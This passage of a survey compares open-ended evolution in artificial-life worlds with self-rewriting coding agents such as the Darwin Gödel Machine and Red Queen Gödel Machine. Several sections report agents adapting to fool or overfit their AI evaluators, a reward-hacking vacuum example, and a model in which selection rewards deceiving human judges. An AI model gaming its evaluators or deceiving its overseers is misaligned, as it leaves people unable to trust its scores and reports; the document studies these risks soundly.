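Tierra uses the same criterion as nature, that programs must copy themselves or disappear, yet it eventually stopped producing novelty. So that criterion can't explain nature's creativity by itself, and removing every score from a system doesn't guarantee open-ended evolution. This result doesn't refute the no-objective argument or the fixed-criterion argument, because each needs only one creative example, and life on Earth is still one. But critics can't assume that a hidden objective is the cause whenever a search stalls, since many other things could stop it.

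One possible reason these worlds stall is their small scale. Tierra's memory had room for only a few hundred programs the length of Ray's original, while Dryden and colleagues put the number of bacteria on Earth at up to 10³⁰. Some participants at the York workshop thought researchers should presume that artificial worlds are open-ended until they find a reason to think otherwise, because the worlds may need more time and space. The best evidence for this view comes from Geb, Alastair Channon's world of simulated creatures with neural networks. According to Taylor and colleagues, Geb passes a strengthened version of the activity-statistics test for unbounded evolution, and its creatures have evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic each other. Geb may be an exception to the general stalling, although its creatures' behaviour becomes harder to identify as evolution continues.

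Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of Geb's most complex creatures rises with the logarithm of the world's size, provided the limit on the size of their neural networks rises too. On that pattern, enlarging the world from 100 to 10,000 would add as much complexity as enlarging it from 10,000 to 1,000,000, so each equal gain requires a much larger increase in size than the last.

Standish suspects that Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust a simple environment. The 2003 experiment is strong evidence that the environment matters, because when Lenski and colleagues changed only the rewards, successes fell from 23 in 50 to none. But any list of rewards is finite, so lengthening it may only postpone the point at which novelty runs out. Ray tried to avoid this limit by letting programs evolve across the internet, a complicated environment that nobody had to design. Standish reports that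 many-celled programs persisted there, but that complexity didn't grow as Ray had hoped.

Ecological feedback, in which organisms become part of each other's environment, helps to maintain variety. Ray's parasite doubled the number of program lengths that survived, and Taylor and colleagues cite work in Avida where coevolution led to greater complexity. But feedback isn't sufficient, because Tierra had plenty of it and still stalled. It may not be necessary either. Nathaniel Virgo argued in York that a large enough space of possibilities, with many different solutions connected by small steps, might be enough without it.

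Standish also considered the source of random mutations. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a short formula, which in theory limits how much complexity a closed system can contain. Replacing the formula with unpredictable signals from the computer's hardware seemed to raise complexity slightly, but the difference was probably not statistically significant.

The effects of how a world encodes heredity are harder to test. In Tierra, the instructions for copying are part of the evolving program, so a mutation can destroy them. Ray saw two communities die out after their genomes had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, and in at least one the last programs left only sterile offspring. The machinery that gives each instruction its meaning belongs to the operating system and can't evolve. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor recommends nearly the opposite for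 the first organisms in an artificial world. The world itself should do most of the copying, so that almost any sequence can be inherited. Sequences should affect their surroundings directly, and organisms should be able to evolve their own machinery for interpreting genes later. His argument is theoretical. Testing it would take two worlds that differ only in how they encode heredity, just as Lenski and colleagues compared populations that differed only in their rewards.

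## Coding agents that rewrite themselves under fixed and changing tests

In Tierra, new kinds of program arise from random errors. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which a program reads its own code, picks something to improve and writes the change. These programs are coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The model usually stays the same while the agent rewrites the scaffold. Several of these systems take their names and methods from evolutionary biology, and their designers present them as steps towards open-ended search. But they also use tests to decide which agents produce new versions, so they are a good place to look for objectives.

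Earlier work on self-improvement relied on people or proofs to tell good changes from bad ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, so part of the criterion for a good change was the user's own judgment. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that doing so was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. For example, an extra tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how its model was trained.

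### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up on proof and tested each change instead. They started with a single agent, built around the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
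2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt a larger set.
4. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.30. The system is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent as the stronger one. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being a parent, however badly it scores.

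The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has both a minimal criterion and a score. An agent stays in the archive if it passes step 4, but how often it becomes a parent depends partly on its score. The score is a fixed objective, which Zhang and colleagues state openly.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues used two standard sets of test tasks, or benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes problems in existing Python software, and in Polyglot, it writes new code in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

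Later systems have far surpassed those scores, but the experiment still shows what this kind of search can find. The agents developed an editing tool that could replace a few words instead of a whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best. Nobody had specified these features, but as with the snowflake yeast, selection for a fixed score produced new structures because they helped raise that score.

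The features also helped with another model and on another test. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in the agents couldn't lead to better edits. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Another version had no archive and always edited its latest working agent. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad edit made later progress harder.

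The second comparison is weaker evidence for the archive than it seems, because a version that always edits its latest agent, however badly that agent scored, lacks selection by score as well as an archive. A better test would compare the full system with one that always edits the best agent so far. The history of the winning agent on SWE-bench gives some idea of the likely result. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line. Lehman and Stanley warn that a goal-based search will miss this kind of detour. This search did have a goal, but the archive allowed it to continue from lower-scoring agents.

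Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a step along "a path that unfolds into endless innovation", but acknowledge that a system tied to fixed coding tasks falls short of that. They suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, "removing the constraint of self-improvement being tied to a single objective". They therefore agree with the critics that the system has an objective and that the objective constrains it.

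### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore pools the test results of an agent and everything descended from it:

clade metaproductivity = tasks solved by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors agents with a high combined success rate across their own results and those of their descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 24 of 90, for a combined rate of 30%. Agent B solves only 4 of 10, but its descendants solve 56 of 90, for a combined rate of 60%. The machine would usually produce its next variant from B, though it chooses with some randomness so that families with few results are sometimes chosen too. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*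 (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure is a little closer to biology, where a type's success also depends on what becomes of its descendants. But it uses the rate at which descendants solve tasks, not the number of descendants that biologists count, so a family of a thousand agents that failed every test would have a rate of zero.

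*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but gives agents more to learn from. Before editing its code, an agent can compare its failures on different tasks, or its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another family. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

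A benchmark is a score with a maximum. An agent at 96.9% can gain at most another 3.1 points, and once it solves everything, the test can't distinguish it from a better agent. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model has the same property. It represents an agent as a list of *L* features, each right or wrong, and compares it with one ideal agent that has them all right. If *d* features are wrong and a task needs *k* features, the chance of solving it is:

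probability of success = ((*L* − *d*) / *L*)^*k*

With 20 features, 4 of them wrong, and tasks that each need 3, the agent solves about 51% of tasks. When *d* reaches zero, it solves all of them and the search ends. The ideal agent is the kind of target that Lehman and Stanley say evolution lacks. It is a simplification made for the proof, and the working system has no access to it, but it fits a search whose only measure of progress is a fixed benchmark.

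### Hyperagents

People wrote the procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to turn test results into instructions for the next edit, and the agents couldn't change it. The system could still get better at improving itself because editing an agent is a coding task, so agents that got better at coding also got better at editing agents. This isn't true of most other skills, since an agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, wouldn't get better at editing its own code.

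In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the editing procedure inside the program it edits. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the tasks, the underlying language models, the evaluation method and the rule for choosing parents all stay fixed.

They tested this on several kinds of task, running each method five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search the robot had to walk, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The median final scores were:

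| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The original agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right one. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version also wasn't statistically significant, but hyperagents did at least as well without anybody rewriting the procedure for each new kind of task.

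Some meta agents had learned practices that were useful elsewhere, such as keeping records of which edits helped and notes on what to try next. Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and gave them 50 rounds to improve a task agent without changing themselves. The score rose by 0.620 when only the meta agent was transferred, by 0.100 when only the task agent was, and not at all when neither was. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could also change, however, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and ones that started from scratch reached 0.610, which isn't a significant difference. The early advantage may therefore not have led to a higher final score.

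Like the LTEE populations that evolved higher mutation rates, these agents changed how the search produces variants while the criterion stayed the same. That makes the search more open-ended in one respect. But Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", partly because the tasks and evaluation were fixed.

Mathematics also sets a very distant limit on self-editing. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that an agent can't, by rewriting itself, settle any question that no program could settle using the same information, because one program could simulate the agent and all its rewrites. So self-editing can't produce a method for determining whether any given program eventually stops. Information from a teacher or an experiment counts as an extra resource and can extend what the agent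 can settle. Lu stresses that this doesn't limit practical improvement, because an agent can keep getting faster and more accurate indefinitely at problems that were already solvable.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators

The tests limit the search much sooner. In an article on their laboratory's website, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their searches stalled when the evaluation stayed fixed, because all the strong candidates ended up looking about equally good. In one experiment, a program that wrote research papers evolved under a fixed AI reviewer until the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the sample. The acceptance rate could then rise no further, whatever the quality of the papers.

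In response, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the reviewers evolve too. The system, named after Van Valen's hypothesis, combines hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method for choosing parents. Each archive entry is a workspace with a task agent, an evaluator and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. When the task is writing papers, the task agent is a writer and the evaluator is a reviewer.

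The search is divided into epochs. During each epoch, a single frozen evaluator judges all the agents' work, so their scores stay comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces new agents and new evaluators, and tests the new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor is a set of real papers labelled with human accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor becomes the judge for the next epoch. If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays.

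To allow for small samples, the system compares evaluators by the level that each one's true accuracy has an estimated 95% chance of exceeding. If the current evaluator has judged 80 of 100 papers correctly, that level is about 0.73. A challenger that has judged 9 of 10 correctly has a higher raw accuracy, but its level is only about 0.64, so it wouldn't take over.

When a new evaluator replaces the old one, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and the results of tests that don't involve an evaluator, such as running a program to see whether it works. Without the erasure, the archive would mix scores based on different standards. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, a new evaluator barely changed how the agents ranked. With erasure, the ranking changed and never returned to the old order, although the best family of agents usually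 survived.

Rescoring old agents costs money, so evaluators can change only at checkpoints, each of which comes after about twice as many evaluations as the one before. The system therefore uses later evaluators for longer.

### Results in coding

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with HGM-H, a version that uses the same search method but keeps its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a recent set of long software tasks, both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Red Queen system's best coder solved 82.1% of the tasks held out from the search, compared with 75.0% for HGM-H's best. GPT-6 Astra with a simple standard scaffold solved 68.8% at the same setting.

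There were only 28 unseen tasks, so 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 tasks solved. Each system was also run only once, so luck could easily account for a difference of two tasks. When Iacob and colleagues let the model reason for longer, the Red Queen coder stayed ahead, by two tasks at one setting and by one task at the other. On Polyglot, it scored 71.7% to HGM-H's 69.9% and used fewer tokens (the units of text that companies bill for when someone uses a model). All these results favor the Red Queen coder, but they don't establish how large its advantage is.

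It is also unclear how far the evolving reviewer added a new criterion on DeepSWE. The coder already had the benchmark's own tests, and the reviewer gave a second opinion on each piece of code. But the reviewer's anchor consisted of code that had passed or failed those same tests, so a good reviewer was mostly one that could predict the test results. This might help the search with more frequent or informative feedback, but it wouldn't give the coder a very different goal.

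### Results in writing papers and proofs

Papers are harder to evaluate than code because nobody can run a paper to see whether it works. Iacob and colleagues gave 100 papers from each writer to a panel of four AI reviewers. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the Red Queen system's best writer and 21.8% of those by HGM-H's writer. The search that found the best writer used about five times as many tokens as HGM-H's, but the reviewers also accepted 38.8% of the papers by another Red Queen writer, whose search used roughly as many tokens as HGM-H's.

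One of the four reviewers had evolved in the Red Queen system. Leaving it out hardly affects the comparison, since the averages become 43.7% and 25.7%. The reviewers' disagreement is a bigger problem. One accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 86% of the same papers. No human reviewers saw any of them. The experiment therefore shows that evolving the reviewer produced a writer that does better with several AI judges, including some that weren't used to select it, but it doesn't show that the writer's papers are better science.

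The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. The provers attempted 20 olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked each proof from 0 to 7. One of the graders had evolved in the Red Queen system.

| Prover | Mean mark | Mean mark without the Red Queen grader | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best from the Red Queen system | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

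The Red Queen prover has the highest mean mark only if its own system's grader is on the panel. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the hand-built prover's proofs. This is what one would expect if the Red Queen prover had partly adapted to the graders it evolved with. But there were only 20 problems, so the differences in mean marks could be due to chance. At a comparable search cost, another Red Queen prover only tied with HGM-H. Iacob and colleagues expect a longer search to do better, but they haven't yet shown this.

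### What the anchor fixes

In the Red Queen system, a writer's score depends on the current reviewer, so two writers can swap ranks when the reviewer changes. Scores therefore can't show whether a writer from one epoch is better than a writer from another, and Iacob and colleagues had to compare them afterwards using an outside panel. Reviewers have a fixed ranking because their scores on the anchor don't depend on anything else in the population.

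The fixed ranking prevents three reviewers from replacing each other in a circle, as the three kinds of bacteria do, because each replacement must do better on the anchor. But it also means that the replacements must end. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the anchor has *N* equally weighted examples and the system measures accuracy on them exactly, there can be at most *N* replacements, because each one must get at least one more example right than the last. After the final replacement, the writers would face a fixed evaluator again.

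Iacob and colleagues concede a more serious limit. The anchor keeps the evaluators from drifting, but they can then improve only at what it already measures. If the people whose decisions make up the anchor overlooked some virtue in a paper, a reviewer that recognised it would gain no advantage. This is close to what critics of open-ended search predict, since the writer's objective changes under a fixed rule for which objectives may replace it.

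The comparison with Van Valen's hypothesis is therefore looser than the name suggests. When a predator becomes faster, slower prey die, so the prey evolve in response to that predator. In the basic Red Queen system, writers adapt to reviewers, but reviewers have to satisfy only the anchor. Even if a writer learned to fool the current reviewer, the test for the next reviewer would stay the same.

HGM-H's reviewer had accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial pool to make reviewers respond to writers. When a reviewer is replaced, the system adds the AI-written papers that reviewer had accepted to the pool and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score depends on accepting the good papers in the anchor, a quarter on rejecting the bad ones, and a quarter on rejecting papers in the pool.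 The pool changes with each replacement, so the limit of *N* replacements no longer applies.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones. But conferences had accepted half of those human papers, and the reviewer's accuracy on them was 80%, compared with 88% for HGM-H's reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are a sensible aim only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. The pool does move the evaluation beyond the anchor, but it does so by adding another of the designers' judgements, namely that reviewers should reject the AI-written papers their predecessors accepted.

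### Changing the tasks or removing the scores

Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the tasks, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper had suggested. Agents wrote reward functions for a robot that was learning to walk, and the experimenters later put obstacles in its path and then widened them. The experimenters tested the agents on a task the search hadn't included, teaching the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only a few searches, and the experimenters planned the obstacles in advance rather than letting the tasks evolve.

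The system in *The Trinity* (2026) renews its own training material while the benchmarks stay the same. Its average score on benchmarks outside the training set rose from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds. The first round accounted for 15.6 of those 22 points. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains were about to stop.

*RSI-Env* (2026) goes further by withholding benchmark scores from the agent. Given only a general instruction to improve, and with its language model unchanged, an agent raised its accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 65.2% to 73.2% and on a mathematics competition from 53.3% to 56.7%, but got worse at answering short factual questions. Agents that received benchmark scores reached 60.0% in mathematics but did even worse on the factual questions. So an agent can improve without seeing a score, though this one still had a goal stated in words and ran its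 own tests to look for failures. A critic would say that the objective had moved from the benchmark into the instruction and the model's criteria for improvement.

### What plays the part of reproduction

In nature, reproduction both creates variants and is the measure of success. These systems separate the two roles. An agent creates a variant by editing its code, but a program outside the agent chooses which agent produces the next variant. Unlike a bacterium in Lenski's flasks, a coding agent would gain nothing by making a thousand copies of itself, because only its test results, or those of its descendants, improve its chances of being chosen.

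The systems differ mainly in how much of this process the agents can change:

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents do the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| How agents plan their edits | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Who judges the results | Fixed tests | Fixed tests | Fixed tests, and evaluators that can be replaced |
| Who chooses parents | Fixed rule | Fixed rule in the main experiments | Fixed rule |

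In Taylor's terms, making variants has become largely intrinsic, because the agents do it themselves and can get better at it. Evaluation was extrinsic in the first two systems. It is partly intrinsic in the Red Queen system, because the evaluators share the agents' workspaces and evolve with them, but the anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators remain extrinsic.

The Darwin Gödel Machine requires that a new agent can still edit code, which is the closest counterpart to "reproduce or disappear". An agent that fails this test can't produce offspring, like the Tierra programs that lost their copying instructions. Unlike an organism, any agent that passes stays in the archive permanently.

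This gives an unexpected ability a better chance than it would have had in the maize experiment, where breeders selected only for oil or protein. If a coding agent developed a skill that no benchmark measures, the Darwin Gödel Machine would still keep it and might later build on it. But the skill would bring the agent more offspring only if it also helped to solve the benchmark's tasks, whereas the bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate multiplied because of it.

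## How far evolution's example carries to engineered AI

People who build open-ended search systems cite evolution because no other known process has kept producing new kinds of things for billions of years without anyone running it. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues for copying it. The paper says that evolution produced the human brain with "no objective function, no designer, no reward model", and concludes that it works in computers with "the same creative force" as in biology. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that a living system sustains its own evolution with materials and energy from its surroundings, whereas people keep redesigning the programs that supposedly improve themselves.

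The first view doesn't fit well with the artificial worlds that stalled. Packard and colleagues wrote in 2019 that artificial-life models still couldn't match biology's degree of open-endedness. But the sceptical view doesn't settle much, because a search could depend on people and still keep finding new things.

### The cases side by side

The table compares ten searches. A criterion counts as fully satisfied if the variants can reach a point where doing better on it brings no advantage.

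| Search | What stays fixed | What applies the criterion | Do the variants change it? | Can they fully satisfy it? | Novelty that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | Reproduce or disappear | Survival, among other organisms | Yes, by changing what it takes to reproduce | No, because rivals keep evolving | New kinds of organisms for almost four billion years |
| Lenski's bacteria | Food, temperature and dilution | Growth in the flask | Partly, by releasing by-products that others eat | Not after 60,000 generations | Growth on citrate in one population, coexisting types in most |
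| Snowflake yeast | Selection for fast sinking | Researchers | No | Not after 600 transfers | Tough, entangled clusters that reproduce as units |
| Illinois maize | Selection for oil or protein content | Breeders | No | Yes, in the low lines | More or less of what kernels already contained |
| Novelty search | The formula for novelty | A program | Yes, each new behaviour makes similar ones worth less | No | Routes through mazes, then slightly different stopping places |
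| Tierra | Copy yourself before the reaper deletes you | The simulated computer | Yes, through parasites and defences | No, because deletion never stops | Parasites, defences and cheats, then trivial variants |
| Avida with rewards | Nine rewarded functions | The simulated computer | No | Yes, the rewards run out | A complex function in 23 of 50 populations |
| Genesis | Resource limits and three comparisons between agents | A program | Partly, because the program adjusts the limits to how many agents are viable | No | Lasting genetic change, but a plateau in complexity |
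| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding benchmark | A test program | No | Yes, at 100% | New editing tools and ways of working |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators | Evaluators that evolve | Partly | Yes, the anchor | Papers that AI reviewers accept more often |

Tierra and life on Earth have similar entries in every column except the last, so nothing in the other columns guarantees lasting novelty. The yeast shows that new structures can evolve even under a fixed score from outside. The clearest pattern is that when outsiders reward one trait or task, most of the novelty serves it. When variants can succeed in any way that leaves more copies, the results are harder to predict, as with the parasites in Tierra and the citrate-eaters in Lenski's flasks, which nobody set out to produce.

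### Success without an evaluator

In nature, an organism counts as fit if its traits have let it survive and reproduce. When a bacterium divides, it has reproduced, and no test was involved that could have scored it wrongly. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) explains that evolutionary computing usually reverses this order. Most programs first test variants for the right traits, then let the ones that pass reproduce.

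In an engineered system, the test stands in for something the designer wants, so a variant can raise its score without providing that thing. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt repeatedly. Natural selection has no separate goal that its test could fail to measure. A parasite that leaves descendants by tricking its host into feeding it has fully succeeded, because evolutionary success consists only of leaving descendants.

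Judges add another problem because a variant can fool them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. That allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness needn't rise, because a program may design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. But Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

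Suppose the score people give a program is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving them. A program with 70 points of ability and none of deception then loses to one with 60 points of ability and 15 of deception. Selection therefore improves both qualities in the population. Harris suggests basing fitness on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. Programs would then have no human judge to deceive, but an objective score can still measure the wrong thing, as the vacuum cleaner's did.

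The model also illustrates how a search can run forever without finding much. No program ever appears twice, so new ones keep coming even when fitness is at its maximum. By then, the differences between programs have almost no effect on which ones people keep.

Ray thought that programs had to copy themselves because otherwise the designer would have to decide in advance how selection worked, and such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes this argument but adds that self-copying doesn't ensure that organisms can discover new ways of exploiting each other. For that, the world must allow new kinds of interaction to evolve.

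### Variants as one another's environment

Other organisms make up much of what an organism has to cope with. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, by contrast, faces the same coding tasks regardless of what the other agents can do. The other agents affect only how often the system picks it as a parent.

Coders and reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine affect each other, but not much like predators and prey, since better eyesight in foxes doesn't give rabbits better eyesight. Iacob and colleagues report that nine in ten accepted edits in their coding search changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so a single good edit tended to improve both.

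Sharma tested whether letting agents alter their surroundings is enough to produce open-ended growth. Agents in Genesis could release a chemical that lingered nearby for longer than an agent's lifetime. The chemical worked as intended in ten runs of 50,000 generations. In ten control runs, agents incurred the penalty for releasing it, but no chemical appeared. The agents' behaviour was equally simple in both groups, which suggests that they ignored the chemical. Sharma concludes that altering the environment won't produce such growth unless it also changes which types of agent succeed.

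That fits Lenski's experiment, where bacteria that released succinate gave an advantage to others that could eat it. But the main measure of complexity was zero in both groups of Genesis runs, so these agents may have been too limited to respond to much.

Designers can make success depend on the rest of the population and still check whether the search is making progress. *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (2020) does this with patterns of cells that compete in two-player versions of the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. One score compares each pattern with others in its population and determines which reproduce. A separate score, which doesn't affect selection, measures how well patterns do against randomly generated opponents.

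The second score is the percentage of opponents a pattern beats, so it can't exceed 100%, and the paper suggests making those opponents harder from time to time. Lenski's frozen ancestors are also used to measure progress, but the bacteria in the flasks never have to compete with them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the benchmark both measures progress and influences which agents become parents, so any flaw in the benchmark also affects the direction of the search.

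### Numbers and time

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, partly because there are so many possible organisms. Evolution also had an enormous number of living organisms to search with. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite an estimate of 10¹⁹ insects alive today, and bacteria are far more numerous.

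They also estimate what it would cost to repeat the evolution of brains in a computer. They allow for 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at any time, and for a billion years of evolution compressed into one year of computing. The simplest models of a neuron need about 1,000 operations for each simulated second, which gives:

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would supply about 15 of the missing 21 orders of magnitude. More detailed models of neurons would raise the requirement to as much as 10⁴⁴.

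An engineer wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's search. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of its selection went into things like contests between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no good way to narrow that range.

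In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues against using human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities and points out another difference. Animals in each generation go through billions of learning steps, and the results are lost when they die. Coding agents, by contrast, pass on the code they have written, and hyperagents can pass on notes about which edits helped.

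This may be why the Darwin Gödel Machine could find useful new tools in only 80 rounds. But the language model that wrote those tools had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is itself a product of biological and cultural evolution. The 80 rounds were therefore only a small part of the search that led to its results.

### Wanting a particular result

Evolution never had to deliver anything in particular. If birds hadn't evolved, nobody would have counted it as a failure. Engineers want software that works or papers worth reading, so they have an objective before they write any code. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which incentives enter an open-ended search:

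- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the agents produced by the search pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

In an ordinary search, the explicit incentives nearly match the results the designer wants. For example, someone who wants a program that classifies images accurately rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives are more like a guess about which conditions will lead to good results, and they may not include those results at all.

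Ecoffet and colleagues apply this to human evolution by treating it as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Humans' own incentives include hunger and sexual desire. These used to be good guides to surviving and having children, but people now overeat and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on people not devoting themselves to reproduction. In AI safety, the aim is usually to prevent a similar gap between what a search rewards and what the resulting systems pursue.

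The three levels help show where a hidden objective might be. Evolution had no ideal objective, since nobody was hoping for anything, but every engineered search has one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* makes a similar point about reward, which comes from evolution in animals but ultimately from engineers' design decisions in artificial learning systems.

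Critics are right that someone has a purpose for every engineered search. That purpose limits what the search finds only if it affects the explicit incentives, the environment or the designer's choice of which results to keep. For instance, Lehman and Stanley hoped for robots that could walk, but novelty search didn't reward walking.

When the incentives don't specify the result, the designer also has less control over it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and whom they may tell. The first might invent new weapons along with the technology, while the second would probably make slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a tension between creativity and control and leave open whether anyone can resolve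 it.

Biology offers mixed evidence on how well people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and failed to fix the problem they were brought in to solve.

Harris provisionally advises that fitness should have an upper bound, which creates the same tension. A bound helps make the outcome predictable, but it also means that the search can reach a point where fitness cannot increase any further.

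### Shifting and constant criteria

Some AI safety researchers use evolution as a warning. They argue that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception, so an AI trained to pursue human values may also end up pursuing something else. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues in response that evolution never selected for one constant thing.

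The post's examples include the peppered moth. Pale moths were harder for birds to see until soot blackened parts of England, which gave dark moths the advantage. When the air became cleaner, pale moths regained it. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but the favoured trait changes with the environment. An engineer can keep selecting for the same thing, so the post treats evolution as weak evidence that an AI would keep the values it was selected for.

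The contrast is less sharp when programs learn by competing with one another, because winning tactics keep changing while the rules for winning stay the same. Evolution is similar if leaving descendants counts as its rule for winning.

A constant criterion may help to produce an AI that reliably does one thing, but it can leave an open-ended search with no improvements to make. The post's point about shifting criteria therefore helps critics answer a designer who cites evolution to defend a fixed benchmark, but not one who lets the ranking change. A changing criterion isn't enough to make a search open-ended, though, since the moths only went from pale to dark and back again.

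### The luck that observers can't see

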